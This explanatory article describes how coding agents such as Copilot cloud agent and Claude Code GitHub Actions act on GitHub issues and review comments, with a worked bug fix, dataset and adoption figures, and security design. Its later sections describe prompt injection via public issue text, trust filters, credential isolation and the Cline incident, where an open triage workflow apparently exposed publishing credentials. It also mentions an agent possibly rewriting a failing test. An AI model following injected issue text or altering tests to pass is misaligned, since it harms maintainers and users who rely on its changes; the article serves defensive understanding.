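# Coding agents that work from issues and review comments: how they work, what bugs they add and how their changes are overseen

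## What are the coding agents that work from issues and review comments?

Programmers who share a project coordinate much of their work through written requests. Someone reports a bug, a programmer fixes it, and a colleague comments on the fix before it is added to the project. Since 2025, several companies have sold AI systems, called coding agents, that can do the programmer's part. When a person assigns a bug report to an agent or mentions the agent in a comment, it edits the code, runs the project's tests, proposes the change and revises it if a reviewer objects. Many of these agents work on GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where developers store and discuss code, and follow the procedures that developers there already used with one another.

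### One bug, without AI

Suppose an open-source calendar program refuses 29 February 2000 as a birthday. The program's code is kept in a repository, which stores the files and the full history of changes to them. A user who finds the bug opens an issue, a written bug report or request that people can comment on and that is kept alongside the code.

A volunteer takes on the issue. She finds a line that treats every year divisible by 100 as an ordinary year, even those divisible by 400, which are leap years. She creates a branch, a parallel version of the code where she can work without changing the main version. She corrects the line there and saves the correction as a commit, a recorded step in the project's history with an author, a date and a short message.

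Next she opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that others can review before it enters the main line. Meta calls this a diff, though elsewhere a diff usually means the line-by-line comparison of old and new code. The pull request triggers continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds and tests each proposed change. One test fails because her edit broke a routine that counts weeks. A bug that breaks behaviour that worked before the change is called a regression. She fixes it in a second commit and the tests pass.

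The project's maintainer reads the change and leaves a review comment on the corrected line, asking for a test of the year 1900, which was not a leap year. She adds one. He approves the pull request and merges it, accepting it into the main line. Many repositories use branch protection, a set of rules that block a merge until the change meets certain conditions, such as an approval. Users still have the faulty calendar until the project publishes a release, a version for them to install. A company that runs a website may instead put merged code on its servers the same day.

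### What makes a system an agent

*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent as a large language model "running in a loop with tool access that aims to complete a given goal". The model itself only produces text, so a surrounding program (the harness) treats some of that text as requests to open a file, change it or run a command, carries them out, and feeds the results back to the model. If the code fails to compile or a test fails, the error becomes input for the model's next attempt.

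Earlier AI tools for programmers worked on smaller tasks. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) compares these tools with agents. Code completion proposes the next few words or lines as the programmer types, and she accepts or ignores them. An assistant in the editor writes a whole function or test on request, and the programmer checks it before using it. An agent takes on an entire feature or ticket. The risks the paper lists increase from minor distraction with completion, to invented code with the assistant, to unintended changes to the repository or its infrastructure with the agent.

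The boundary between assistant and agent has since blurred, because editors now contain agents too. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* distinguishes "agent mode" in the editor, which changes files on the developer's own machine, from the cloud agent, which works in the background in a temporary environment on GitHub's infrastructure. A developer using agent mode can watch the edits and interrupt, but the first person to look closely at a background agent's work may be its reviewer. A background agent starts in response to a trigger, an event such as an assignment or a mention in a comment, so the choice of triggers determines who can start it.

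### From suggested edits to assigned issues

Google automated one step of the exchange in 2023. *Resolving code review comments with ML* (Frömmgen and Kharatyan, 2023) reports that Google's reviewers wrote millions of comments a year, and that developers spent an average of about an hour of active work getting each change from review to submission. Google trained a model on past changes, the comments on them and the edits that resolved those comments. The model predicted an edit for each new comment, and if its confidence was high enough, the suggestion appeared beside the comment, where the developer could preview and apply it. Developers applied many of these suggestions, but the system was not an agent by the definition above, because it made one prediction per comment and a person decided what to do with it.

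GitHub's Copilot began as a code completion tool. In 2025 GitHub added a coding agent to which users could assign an issue, as if to a colleague. The agent copied the repository into a virtual machine, pushed its commits to a draft pull request (one not yet ready for review) and then asked the user for a review. If the user left comments asking for changes, the agent proposed new code. Users could follow the work in a session log, the stored record of what an agent read, ran and changed during one run. GitHub recommended the agent for "low-to-medium complexity tasks in well-tested codebases", a narrower role than the talk of AI teammates around such products suggested.

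By March 2026 GitHub had renamed the product Copilot cloud agent. GitHub's *Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced that the agent could now answer questions about a codebase, draft a plan for approval, or work on a branch without a pull request. There are also more ways to start the agent. A user can mention @copilot in a comment on an existing pull request, and a team can set up automations that start the agent on a schedule or whenever someone opens an issue. GitHub's *Copilot usage metrics API adds agent app activity* lists a further addition, automations that run when anyone comments on an issue or pull request, so a comment can start a run even if its writer never meant to address an agent.

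Other companies offer agents that fit into the same exchange, though each leaves different marks on a project:

- Claude Code, from Anthropic, is best known as a tool that developers run on their own machines; its GitHub Actions version answers comments that mention it.
- Codex, from OpenAI, and the agents of the code editor Cursor can run in the cloud and deliver their work as pull requests, as Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, describe them.
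- Devin, from the company Cognition, opens pull requests under a bot account of its own and also commits directly.
- Jules is Google's agent. Khosravani and Mockus found its commits in 16,924 projects within nine months of its launch.
- OpenHands, an open-source agent, also has a GitHub account, and Robbes and colleagues point to a pull request in which a user gave it further tasks.

GitHub's Agent HQ feature also lets paying Copilot subscribers use competing agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in their projects, heise online reported in *GitHub: "Generative AI is now the standard"*. Coding agents differ in how much of the process they handle. When Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026) described the field in *AIDev*, some could open a pull request but could not yet respond to review comments on it.

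### The AIDev dataset

Much of the research on these agents uses AIDev, a public collection of pull requests that agents wrote on GitHub. Li and colleagues gathered 456,535 pull requests for the first edition, which runs to 22 June 2025. The enlarged edition runs to 1 August 2025 and holds 932,791, from 116,211 repositories. Li and colleagues also curated a subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity), and added their review comments, commit changes and event history.

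They found the pull requests by searching GitHub for marks that each agent usually leaves. The table lists the searches Li and colleagues published with the first edition, Khosravani and Mockus's totals per agent for the enlarged edition, and the curated counts from *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026).

| Agent | Mark searched for | Full dataset | Curated subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | branch name begins "codex/" | 814,522 | 21,799 |
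| GitHub Copilot | branch name begins "copilot/", account is Copilot's | 50,447 | 4,970 |
| Cursor | branch name begins "cursor/" | 32,941 | 1,541 |
| Devin | author is Devin's bot account | 29,744 | 4,827 |
| Claude Code | text contains "Co-Authored-By: Claude" | 5,137 | 459 |

Codex accounts for 87% of the full dataset and 65% of the curated subset, so averages across AIDev's "AI agents" largely reflect Codex as it was in the summer of 2025.

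The searches also miss much of the agents' work, because users can turn the marks off: Claude Code has a setting that removes its signature, and Codex lets users change the branch prefix. Many developers also let an agent commit directly to the repository without a pull request. Khosravani and Mockus measured this gap by searching commits in an archive of more than 180 million repositories. Over the period AIDev covers, they found 7,102 repositories with Claude Code commits, and AIDev lacked 79% of them. But their method found only 37 of AIDev's 84,704 Codex repositories, because many projects squash a pull request when they merge it, which combines its commits into one new commit and removes the agent's name.

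The direct commits that AIDev leaves out differ in kind from the pull requests it holds. Devin makes both, so Khosravani and Mockus could compare them for a single agent. New features made up 45% of its pull requests that carried a standard type label but 21% of its direct commits, while fixes made up 27% of those pull requests and 46% of the commits. The comparison is loose because the two samples came from different sets of repositories, but the gap is large.

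AIDev also includes repositories because an agent was active in them, and *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) warns that they are not a random sample of GitHub. The dataset is not limited to work that began with an issue, either. Its curated subset contains 4,923 recorded links between pull requests and issues, so at most about 15% of the subset's pull requests have one. Some of the rest may have started from an issue that nobody linked, but a developer typing a request into Codex produces the same kind of record as a maintainer assigning a bug.

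### How widely developers use them

Robbes and colleagues searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces of coding agents: instruction files written for agents, commits naming an agent as author or co-author, and pull requests from agents. They estimated adoption at 22.20% to 28.66% on 21 February 2026.

The lower figure counts projects with a detected trace, and the upper one adds an estimate of undetected use. For example, in an early April rerun, 18,768 of 127,670 projects had agent files or references to them, but only 64.66% of these also had commits that revealed an agent. Commit traces therefore missed about a third of the projects with such files. Another 15,015 projects were detected by commits alone. If commit traces miss the same proportion of agent-using projects without such files, there are about 23,222 of those projects, and the estimate rises from 26.46% to 32.89%. Nobody has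 checked that assumption.

Adoption of coding agents is clearly rising, though its exact level is less certain. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) put it at 15% to 19% in mid-October 2025, and the estimate from Robbes and colleagues had reached 31.63% to 38.23% by the end of May 2026. Adoption is much higher in new projects. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) estimated it at 71.83% to 76.15% among 12,794 projects that began after 29 August 2025, though a great many of these projects were themselves about AI agents.

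A project counts as an adopter if it has a single trace of agent use, so these percentages are a poor measure of how much code agents write. Among older projects with signs of use, about a fifth had agents involved in more than 20% of commits, and nearly a third had no detectable agent commits. Counts of pull requests are a better measure of the volume of work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports traceable AI involvement in 17.2% of the pull requests submitted in the second quarter of 2026 to the repositories it covers. Amplifying's *Agent Trends*, a running tracker of public GitHub, showed an agent's mark on 32.5% of sampled pull requests through 27 September 2026 and on 21% through 31 October. A change that large within five weeks is probably due more to the sampling than to developers' habits. All of these counts leave out private repositories,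 which hold around 82% of the source code on GitHub, according to heise online.

Amplifying's counts per agent also show how much the field has changed since data collection for AIDev ended. Claude Code accounts for about two thirds of the pull requests in Amplifying's weekday counts but less than 1% of those in AIDev. From May to October 2026, its mark appeared on roughly 94,000 public pull requests per weekday, compared with about 29,000 for Codex and 2,700 for Copilot's agent. The Claude Code and Codex figures are estimates, and the mark does not show whether a comment, an assigned issue or a developer at a keyboard started the work.

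## How does a comment become a code change?

Ordinary software handles the beginning and end of a coding agent's run. It detects the request, collects text for the prompt, starts a machine and later publishes the result. In between, a language model decides which files to read, what to change, which commands to run and when to stop. Copilot cloud agent and Claude Code GitHub Actions both work this way. GitHub built nearly all of the surrounding software for Copilot, while a project that uses Claude Code GitHub Actions writes part of it.

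An invented bug can serve to follow a run from start to finish. A shop records its sales in a small web program. The owner opens an issue: when he filters the sales by month and chooses April, the list stops at the 29th. The filter consists of two Python functions:

```python
def month_bounds(year, month):
    last = calendar.monthrange(year, month)[1]
    return datetime(year, month, 1), datetime(year, month, last)

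def in_month(sale, year, month):
    start, end = month_bounds(year, month)
    return start <= sale.time <= end
```

For April, `month_bounds` returns 1 April and 30 April. Python treats a date without a time of day as midnight at the start of that day. A sale at 2 p.m. on 30 April therefore comes after `end`, and the filter drops it.

### The trigger

The project's maintainer opens the issue and picks Copilot from the list of possible assignees. She could also assign it from the command line, or a program could do so through GitHub's programming interface. GitHub checks that she has write access (permission to change the repository's code), and an eyes emoji appears on the issue.

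The pull request comes next, before the model has written any code. According to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*, Copilot creates a branch whose name begins with `copilot/` and opens a draft pull request within a few seconds. A pull request needs at least one commit, so Copilot starts with an empty one (Microsoft, *GitHub Copilot cloud agent*). If a user types the task into GitHub's agents panel instead, Copilot works on a branch and opens a pull request only if the user asks for one.

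### What the model receives

GitHub's software then builds the prompt from the issue's title, its description, the comments posted so far and any instructions the maintainer typed while assigning it. The agent also uses the repository's custom instructions, short notes that can explain how to build and test the project's code. The software filters out characters that GitHub's pages do not display, because someone could use them to hide instructions in an issue. Some subscribers can also turn on Copilot Memory, which stores details the agent worked out about the repository in earlier runs.

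For the invented issue, the available text looks like this:

| Text | Where it appears | Does the model receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Month filter leaves out the last day" | issue title | yes |
| "When I choose April, the sales list stops at the 29th." | issue description | yes |
| "Confirmed. A 2 p.m. sale on 30 April is missing." | comment made before the assignment | yes |
| "Keep the change small." | maintainer's extra instructions | yes |
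| "Run the tests with pytest. The program stores all times in UTC." | custom instructions | yes |
| "Report headings use the same dates, so please leave `month_bounds` alone." | comment made ten minutes after the assignment | no |

A colleague posted the last comment, a warning, under the bug report. That was the natural place for it, but Copilot does not see comments that people add to an issue after assigning it. A programmer working on the issue could have read the warning and avoided a mistake. GitHub advises users to put new information on the pull request instead of on the issue.

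### The temporary machine

The agent works on a temporary machine supplied by GitHub Actions, a service that runs jobs in response to events in a repository. Many projects already use it for CI. By default the machine runs Ubuntu Linux and has restricted internet access.

Before the model can test the sales program, the machine needs Python and the libraries the program uses. A project can list the installation commands in `copilot-setup-steps.yml`, and GitHub Actions runs them before the model starts. Without that file, the agent has to work out what to install by trial and error. GitHub's *About customizing Copilot cloud agent's development environment* calls this "slow and unreliable" and warns that the agent may be unable to download private packages.

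If a setup command fails, Copilot skips the remaining setup commands and starts work with whatever the machine has. If pytest, the program that runs the project's tests, is missing, the model may edit code that it cannot test. The setup steps appear in the session log, so a reviewer who reads only the code could miss the failure.

The surrounding software also sets limits that the model cannot change. GitHub stops each session after 59 minutes, even if the work is unfinished. The agent can change only one repository per run and open only one pull request per task.

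### Finding the code and choosing a plan

The model has a description of the bug but still has to find the faulty code. Most repositories are too large to fit in a prompt, so the model requests parts of them through the harness, such as a list of files, the contents of one file or the results of a word search. Copilot also has semantic code search, which looks for code with a related meaning as well as exact matches. A search for "monthly sales filter" could find `in_month` even though the function doesn't contain that phrase.

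The model chooses what to search for and when to stop reading, while the search tool determines which results come back. In the example, the model reads both functions and their tests, then stops. One more search, for other code that calls `month_bounds`, would have made up for the comment it never received by finding the report page, which prints the two dates in its heading.

Next the model plans to move the end of the month later so that it includes the whole last day. On GitHub's website, a user can ask Copilot for a plan and correct it before any coding starts. When a user assigns Copilot an issue instead, it goes straight to a pull request, so nobody checks the plan first unless someone watches the session and steps in.

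That matters when a request has more than one reasonable meaning. "The last day" could mean the last day in the shop's time zone or in UTC, the world's reference time, which the program uses to store times. If the shop is in New York, a sale at 9 p.m. on 30 April is stored as 1 a.m. on 1 May. The shop owner would probably count it as an April sale. A model that reads only the issue and the filter might end the month at midnight UTC and write a test based on the same assumption, which would pass. The afternoon sale would return to the list, but the evening sale would still be missing.

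GitHub recommends that a task describe the problem clearly, give complete criteria for a good solution and point to the files that need changing. Here, one sentence would show which time zone decides the month: "A sale at 9 p.m. New York time on 30 April must appear under April." The rest of the example assumes instead that the shop keeps its books in UTC.

### The first edit, a failing test and the second edit

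The model proposes a change to one line of `month_bounds`, and the harness writes it to the file. In the comparison below, a minus sign marks the old line and a plus sign marks the new one.

```diff
-    return datetime(year, month, 1), datetime(year, month, last)
+    return datetime(year, month, 1), datetime(year, month, last) + timedelta(days=1)
```

For April, `end` is now midnight at the start of 1 May. The model asks to run the tests. The harness runs pytest on the temporary machine and returns the output, shortened here:

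```text
FAILED test_first_of_next_month_is_excluded
A sale at 2026-05-01 00:00 appears in April
```

The edit restored the missing afternoon's sales but introduced a regression. `in_month` accepts any time up to and including `end`, so a sale at exactly midnight on 1 May now counts as an April sale, which it did not before the edit.

Pytest establishes that the test failed, but the model has to interpret the failure. It could correct the code, decide that the test is out of date and rewrite it, or try something unrelated, and agents' retries do not always converge on a correct fix. In this run, the model finds the cause and changes the comparison so that it excludes `end` itself:

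```diff
-    return start <= sale.time <= end
+    return start <= sale.time < end
```

All the tests now pass. None of them checks the report heading, which has just become wrong.

Copilot's harness also runs security checks automatically, whether or not the model calls them. CodeQL, GitHub's code analysis tool, looks for known kinds of vulnerability and error. Another scan looks for passwords and keys in the new code, and a third checks any added libraries against a database of known flaws. If a check finds a problem, the agent tries to fix it. None of these scans is designed to detect that a report covers the wrong dates. A project can also add its own commands, called hooks, that run at fixed points in the session.

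The model then stops and writes a summary. The harness can enforce the time limit and run the scans, but it can't independently check whether the shop owner's problem is solved.

### From commit to review

The model's edits exist only on the temporary machine until the agent commits and pushes them to GitHub. The agent writes the commit message. The surrounding software names Copilot as the author and the maintainer as co-author, signs the commit and adds a link to the session log. It also allows an agent that started from an issue to push only to its own `copilot/` branch, so the agent cannot put the fix straight into the main branch.

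Copilot updates the description of the draft pull request and asks the maintainer for a review, and GitHub notifies her. The agent has run the tests on its own machine, but the project's CI has not run. By default, CI waits until someone with write access clicks "Approve and run workflows". CI jobs can access passwords and other secrets, and GitHub advises people to inspect the changes before approving, especially changes to the files that define those jobs. An administrator can turn off this approval step.

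The maintainer reads the change and starts CI, which passes. She then runs the branch on her own computer and opens the April report. Its heading says "Sales from 1 April to 1 May". She comments on the pull request:

> @copilot The report heading now ends on 1 May. Please put `month_bounds` back as it was and change only the filter. Add a test for a sale on the last afternoon of the month.

Her mention starts a new session. Copilot keeps context from earlier sessions on the same pull request, so she does not have to explain the bug again. In her comment, she names the symptom, the function to restore and the test to add. If she had written only "the dates are still wrong", it would have been unclear whether she meant the filter or the heading, and the model's own tests would not have helped. When there are several comments, GitHub recommends submitting them as one batch.

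The agent makes the change, runs the tests again and pushes this commit:

```diff
Leave month_bounds unchanged and fix the filter

Author: Copilot
Co-author: the maintainer

 def month_bounds(year, month):
     last = calendar.monthrange(year, month)[1]
-    return datetime(year, month, 1), datetime(year, month, last) + timedelta(days=1)
+    return datetime(year, month, 1), datetime(year, month, last)

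 def in_month(sale, year, month):
     start, end = month_bounds(year, month)
-    return start <= sale.time < end
+    return start <= sale.time < end + timedelta(days=1)

+def test_last_afternoon_is_included():
+    sale = Sale(time=datetime(2026, 4, 30, 14))
+    assert in_month(sale, 2026, 4)
```

`month_bounds` again returns 30 April, so the heading is right. The filter itself adds a day to that date and accepts every sale before 1 May. The new test would have failed on the original code, so it would also catch the old bug if it came back.

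According to GitHub, mentioning Copilot in a comment can also start it on a pull request that a person wrote, although Microsoft lists this among the things the agent cannot do. GitHub says the agent adds its commits to that person's branch by default, so anyone who wants a separate pull request has to ask for one in the comment.

### The same job with Claude Code GitHub Actions

Claude Code GitHub Actions runs on the same GitHub service, but a file in the repository controls when and how it starts. Such a file is called a workflow. An administrator installs Anthropic's GitHub app, stores a key that pays for use of the model, and adds the workflow to the folder `.github/workflows/`. A short one for the sales program could look like this, adapted from the example in Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions*:

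```yaml
name: Claude on request
on:
  issue_comment:
    types: [created]
jobs:
  fix:
    if: contains(github.event.comment.body, '@claude')
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    timeout-minutes: 30
    permissions:
      contents: write
      issues: write
      pull-requests: write
      actions: read
      id-token: write
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v6
      - run: pip install -r requirements.txt
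      - uses: anthropics/claude-code-action@v1
        with:
          anthropic_api_key: ${{ secrets.ANTHROPIC_API_KEY }}
          claude_args: '--max-turns 20 --allowedTools "Bash(pytest:*)"'
```

From top to bottom, the lines do the following:

- `name` gives the workflow a label in GitHub's list of runs.
- `on` introduces the events that start the workflow. `issue_comment` with `types: [created]` selects new comments on issues and in the main conversation of pull requests. It leaves out comments attached to particular lines of code, which need a separate entry, `pull_request_review_comment`.
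- `jobs` introduces the work to do, and `fix` is the name of the only job.
- `if` skips the job unless the comment contains "@claude".
- `runs-on` asks for a temporary machine with Ubuntu Linux.
- `timeout-minutes` ends the job after half an hour.
- `permissions` introduces the list of what the job may do on GitHub. `contents: write` allows changes to the code, `issues: write` and `pull-requests: write` allow comments and other changes there, and `actions: read` gives access to CI results. `id-token: write` lets the job prove its identity, so that it can act through Anthropic's app.
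- `steps` introduces the commands, which run in order. `actions/checkout` copies the repository to the machine, and `pip install` installs the libraries listed in the project's `requirements.txt`.
- `anthropics/claude-code-action@v1` starts Anthropic's software, and `with` introduces its settings.
- `anthropic_api_key` takes the key from GitHub's store of secrets, so the key itself never appears in the file.
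- `claude_args` limits the agent to 20 turns, or rounds of the loop between model and tools, and allows it to run pytest.

Suppose the maintainer writes "@claude fix this" under the shop owner's issue. GitHub checks the comment against `on` and `if`, starts the machine and runs the steps. Anthropic's software confirms that a person with write access made the request, gathers the text from GitHub and posts a comment that it will update with progress. The model then begins to search and edit. It can also use `CLAUDE.md`, a file of project rules that serves much the same purpose as Copilot's custom instructions.

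Claude's run ends differently from Copilot's. According to *Capabilities and Limitations*, a file in the action's repository, Claude pushes its commits to a new branch and gives the maintainer a link to a pre-filled pull request form. She decides whether to submit it. If she mentions Claude on an open pull request instead, Claude adds commits to that pull request's branch.

The colleague's late warning would start a second run only if it mentioned @claude. A run that begins on an issue always creates a new branch, so the project could then have two competing fixes, one that breaks the heading and one that does not. As with Copilot, corrections belong on the pull request once there is one.

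The workflow can also run Claude without a mention. If the project adds a `prompt` setting, the agent carries out that fixed instruction whenever a chosen event occurs, such as the opening of a pull request or a set time of day. By default, its results go to the log of the workflow run, where people may not think to look. With a plain-text prompt, Claude can't use the command line until the project grants access, so a workflow that asks for a tested fix must allow the test command.

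### How the two designs differ

| | Copilot cloud agent | Claude Code GitHub Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Who defines the run | mostly GitHub, with optional project settings | the project, in a workflow file |
| Preparing the machine | optional setup file, otherwise trial and error | steps in the workflow |
| Where progress appears | pull request and session log | one updated comment, or the workflow log for fixed prompts |
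| Pull request for an assigned or mentioned issue | Copilot opens a draft at the start | a person opens it at the end, by default |
| CI on the agent's commits | waits for a person's approval, by default | starts automatically if the project has set it up correctly |
| Limit on a run | 59 minutes | whatever turn and time limits the project chooses |

The Claude design gives a project more control but also more ways to make a mistake. For example, the agent normally pushes its commits through Anthropic's app, and those commits can start the project's CI. Some projects instead give the action GitHub's default token, a temporary credential that GitHub creates for each workflow run. GitHub does not start workflows for commits made with that token, so a pull request can show no failed tests because no tests ran. With Copilot, the tests also do not run at first, but the approval button makes the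 reason visible.

The designs now start in more similar ways because Copilot's automations, which don't need a workflow file, can respond to many of the same events as Claude. GitHub's *About Copilot automations* lists new pull requests among the triggers, and *Trigger Copilot automations with comments* (2026) announced in August 2026 that a project could choose the comment text that starts a run.

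GitHub has released a third design, Agentic Workflows, in which the agent can only read the repository by default and separate jobs make the changes it requests. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that this separation does not cover workflows that give the agent write permission directly or add custom jobs.

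## Whose comments may direct an agent?

Suppose the sales program is an open-source project. A stranger opens the issue about the missing last day of the month and adds at the end that weeks should start on Sunday. The maintainer wants the month filter fixed and has not thought about weeks. She assigns the issue to an agent. A human programmer would probably ask her before changing the day weeks start on. The model gets her instructions and the stranger's description in the same prompt and has to determine from the text which requests to carry out.

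The harness can label each piece of text with its author, but the label is just more text for the model to interpret. The model can ignore it, unlike a limit on its permissions. This makes prompt injection possible, where someone puts instructions in text that an agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them. Developers train most models to resist such text, and filters can block the obvious cases. But GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* calls content filtering a "cat-and-mouse game", because attackers keep rewording their text. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that researchers found in 2026 that text in public issues could steer agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and that the companies issued fixes.

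A project has to decide who may start a run and, separately, whose text the agent reads during it. In the example, only the maintainer could start the agent, but the agent also read the stranger's sentence about weeks.

### Who may start a run

GitHub tightened the rule for its own agent in August 2025. Copilot would act on a pull request comment only if it mentioned @copilot and its writer had write access, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent*. Reviewers could then discuss a change without Copilot treating their remarks as commands. People without write access could still comment, but someone on the project had to decide which of their suggestions to pass on to Copilot.

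Requiring write access is sensible because anyone who has it could make the same change by hand. Claude Code GitHub Actions and OpenAI's equivalent for Codex also require it by default. Claude Code GitHub Actions also blocks bots, so that they cannot keep starting the agent in a loop. Requiring write access saves money too, because anyone can open an issue on a public project, and GitHub's *Example* warns that each agent run this triggers uses computing time and tokens, the units in which AI companies bill for text.

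The same restriction makes it hard to use an agent to sort new issues as they arrive, because most people who report bugs to a public project do not have write access to it. The makers therefore allow exceptions. A project that uses Anthropic's software can allow particular users without write access, or everyone, and OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* describes a similar list of trusted accounts. Copilot's automations ignore events from people without write access unless the project opts in. GitHub offers those automations only in private and internal repositories, which the general public cannot see.

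Scheduled runs have no requester, so Anthropic's software skips the write-access check for them. If a project schedules an agent to go through new issues every night, the agent may read everything that strangers wrote that day.

### Whose text the agent reads

GitHub's security documentation states that Copilot cloud agent never receives comments from people without write access, even when a maintainer starts the run. But a maintainer can assign the agent an issue that a stranger wrote. Zhade (2025), in *How GitHub's agentic security principles make our AI agents as secure*, asks whether the person who filed the issue or the person who assigned it is then directing the agent. GitHub's design treats it as the person who assigned the issue, and the agent works within that person's permissions.

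She can take that responsibility only if she knows what the agent will read. GitHub filters out hidden text so that she can learn this by reading the issue carefully before assigning it. The filter does not help if she skims the issue, or if a harmful request looks like a normal part of a bug report. The agent also reads files in the repository and sometimes web pages, and the check on commenters covers neither.

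The other two makers leave more of the filtering to the project. Claude Code GitHub Actions has an optional setting that lets a project list the people whose comments reach the model. OpenAI advises projects to clean text from issues, pull requests and commit messages before passing it to Codex.

GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which separate the agent from the jobs that write to the repository, can filter text by its origin. The software gives each item a trust level based on who wrote it and whether the project has accepted it. The project sets a minimum level, and the software removes anything below it before the model sees it. GitHub defines four levels that a project can choose as its minimum:

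| Minimum level | What the agent can read | Example of a suitable job |
|---|---|---|
| merged | merged pull requests and commits in the main line | reviewing or reorganising code |
| approved | also text from the project's owners, members and collaborators | updating documentation |
| unapproved | also text from other contributors, including first-time ones | sorting issues from the community |
| none | also text from people with no history on the project | detecting spam |

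Public repositories use "approved" unless the project chooses another level. The filter's decision does not depend on wording, so rewording an attack does not get it through. But this filter would also remove the stranger's valid report about the month filter. The maintainer can let the report through by adding a label that the project has set up for this purpose, or with a thumbs-up if the project has turned on that feature. Either way, she has to read the report first, and if she approves it, the agent also gets the sentence about weeks.

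Text can also get a level that doesn't match its real author. GitHub Next acknowledges that if someone takes over a maintainer's account, the software will still label that person's comments as approved. Private repositories have no minimum level by default, and everything in them counts as approved anyway. If the shop's website copied customers' complaints into issues in a private repository, the filter would treat the customers' words like the maintainer's own.

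### What a misled agent can do

An agent that sorts public issues has to read what the public writes. Some misleading text will probably get through, so the damage depends on what the agent can do. GitHub designed Agentic Workflows on the assumption that an agent will try to read, write and send things it should not (*Under the hood*, 2026).

After the read-only agent in these workflows stops, other software checks the changes it requested. The project chooses which kinds of change to allow and can limit their number, for example to three pull requests per run. The software also removes secrets and can remove web addresses. A wrong fix in a single permitted pull request would pass these checks, so a person still has to find the mistake. If the project allows comments without a sensible limit, a misled agent could post more than the maintainers can read.

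What "read-only" covers is worth checking in each product. OpenAI's action for Codex has a "read-only" setting that prevents Codex from changing files or using the network, but Codex still runs with elevated privileges on the machine. OpenAI warns projects not to rely on the setting alone to protect secrets.

**Credentials.** Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in agentic world* (2026) describes a workflow that reads public text as high-risk if it can also reach secrets, read files or communicate with the outside. Makers of coding agents try to break up that combination. Copilot does not automatically receive the secrets that a project's CI uses, and GitHub cancels the agent's access token when the session ends. Agentic Workflows keep even the key for the AI model out of the agent's reach. A separate program holds the key and forwards the agent's requests to the model.

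These limits block some legitimate work, since an agent without the password to a test database cannot run the tests that need it. Withholding release credentials is easier to justify. They let their holder publish a new version of the software to its users, which a job that sorts issues never needs to do. Keeping them out of that job's settings may still not be enough, since jobs in one repository can affect each other in ways that their permission lists do not show.

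If an agent obtains private information, a firewall can make it harder to send out. Copilot's firewall allows connections to GitHub and, by default, to common sites for downloading software packages. When it blocks a connection, a warning on the pull request shows the address and the command that tried to reach it. GitHub says the firewall covers commands that the agent runs through its command-line tool, but not the project's setup steps or Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which are programs that give the agent extra tools. GitHub also warns that a sophisticated attack may get past the firewall. Because the agent needs GitHub to do its work, the firewall cannot stop it from repeating private information in a public pull request.

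By default, a person must approve CI runs on Copilot's changes, following GitHub's rule for outside contributors to open-source projects. This lets a person stop a misled agent's code before it can reach CI's secrets. It can also prevent chain reactions in which one automation opens a pull request that triggers another automation. But developers have to wait for approval to find out whether the tests pass. Administrators have been able to turn the step off since March 2026, when GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced the setting.

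The agent reads the text and runs its own commands on its temporary machine before anyone is asked to approve. Approval protects only what happens next, and only if the person reads the change first rather than approving just to see the test results.

### The Cline incident

Cline, a company that makes an open-source coding agent of the same name, used AI to sort the issues on its public repository. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives the company's account of what went wrong.

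On 21 December 2025 Cline added an issue-sorting workflow that ran Claude through Anthropic's GitHub action whenever someone opened an issue. The company had turned off the write-access check for everyone, so any GitHub user could start a run, and it had given Claude access to the command line. The workflow's GitHub permissions let it read the repository and write to issues, but not change the code. However, it was poorly separated from the nightly release workflow, which had access to Cline's publishing credentials, so someone who gained control of the issue-sorting workflow could have reached the release workflow too.

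Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the problem privately on 1 January 2026. Cline did nothing about the report until he made it public on 9 February. It then removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and began to replace its credentials. One of these was a token for npm, a public registry of JavaScript software. Cline deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. Staff checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page did not list the exposed token.

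At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool, which had around 90,000 downloads a week. The security company StepSecurity detected the release 14 minutes later, according to the times in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. Cline had published a corrected version and revoked the token by 11:23 a.m., so the unauthorised package was available for about eight hours.

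The package installed a second program, OpenClaw, on users' machines without asking. OpenClaw is a legitimate open-source project, and Cline found that the package's main program file was byte-for-byte identical to the one in the previous release. The company also checked the releases published through its other channels since 21 December, along with the commits to its main branch, and found nothing else unauthorised. The limit on the workflow's permissions had therefore protected the source code, as intended, but not the publishing credentials.

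It is less clear who published the package and how that person got the token. Rizwan presents the issue-sorting workflow as the cause, but he explains only what an attacker could have done with it and gives no evidence of the theft itself. According to the AI Incident Database, an unknown actor "reportedly" used the workflow to obtain the credentials. The security company Socket called the same route "suspected". Khan said he tested the weakness on a copy of Cline's repository and did no overt testing on the original. The theft probably happened through the workflow, but this is an inference from the fact that the weakness was real and led to the right credentials.

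Two of the failures had little to do with AI. Cline left a security report unanswered for more than five weeks, and it deleted the wrong token. If it had deleted the right one on 9 February, that token would no longer have worked on the 17th.

Cline removed its AI issue-sorting workflows and said any future automation of this kind would have read-only access and no command line. It also stopped using shared storage in workflows that handle publishing credentials. It no longer keeps long-lived npm tokens, and each new version carries a signed record of the commit and workflow run that produced it. Staff who replace a credential must now test that the old one has stopped working.

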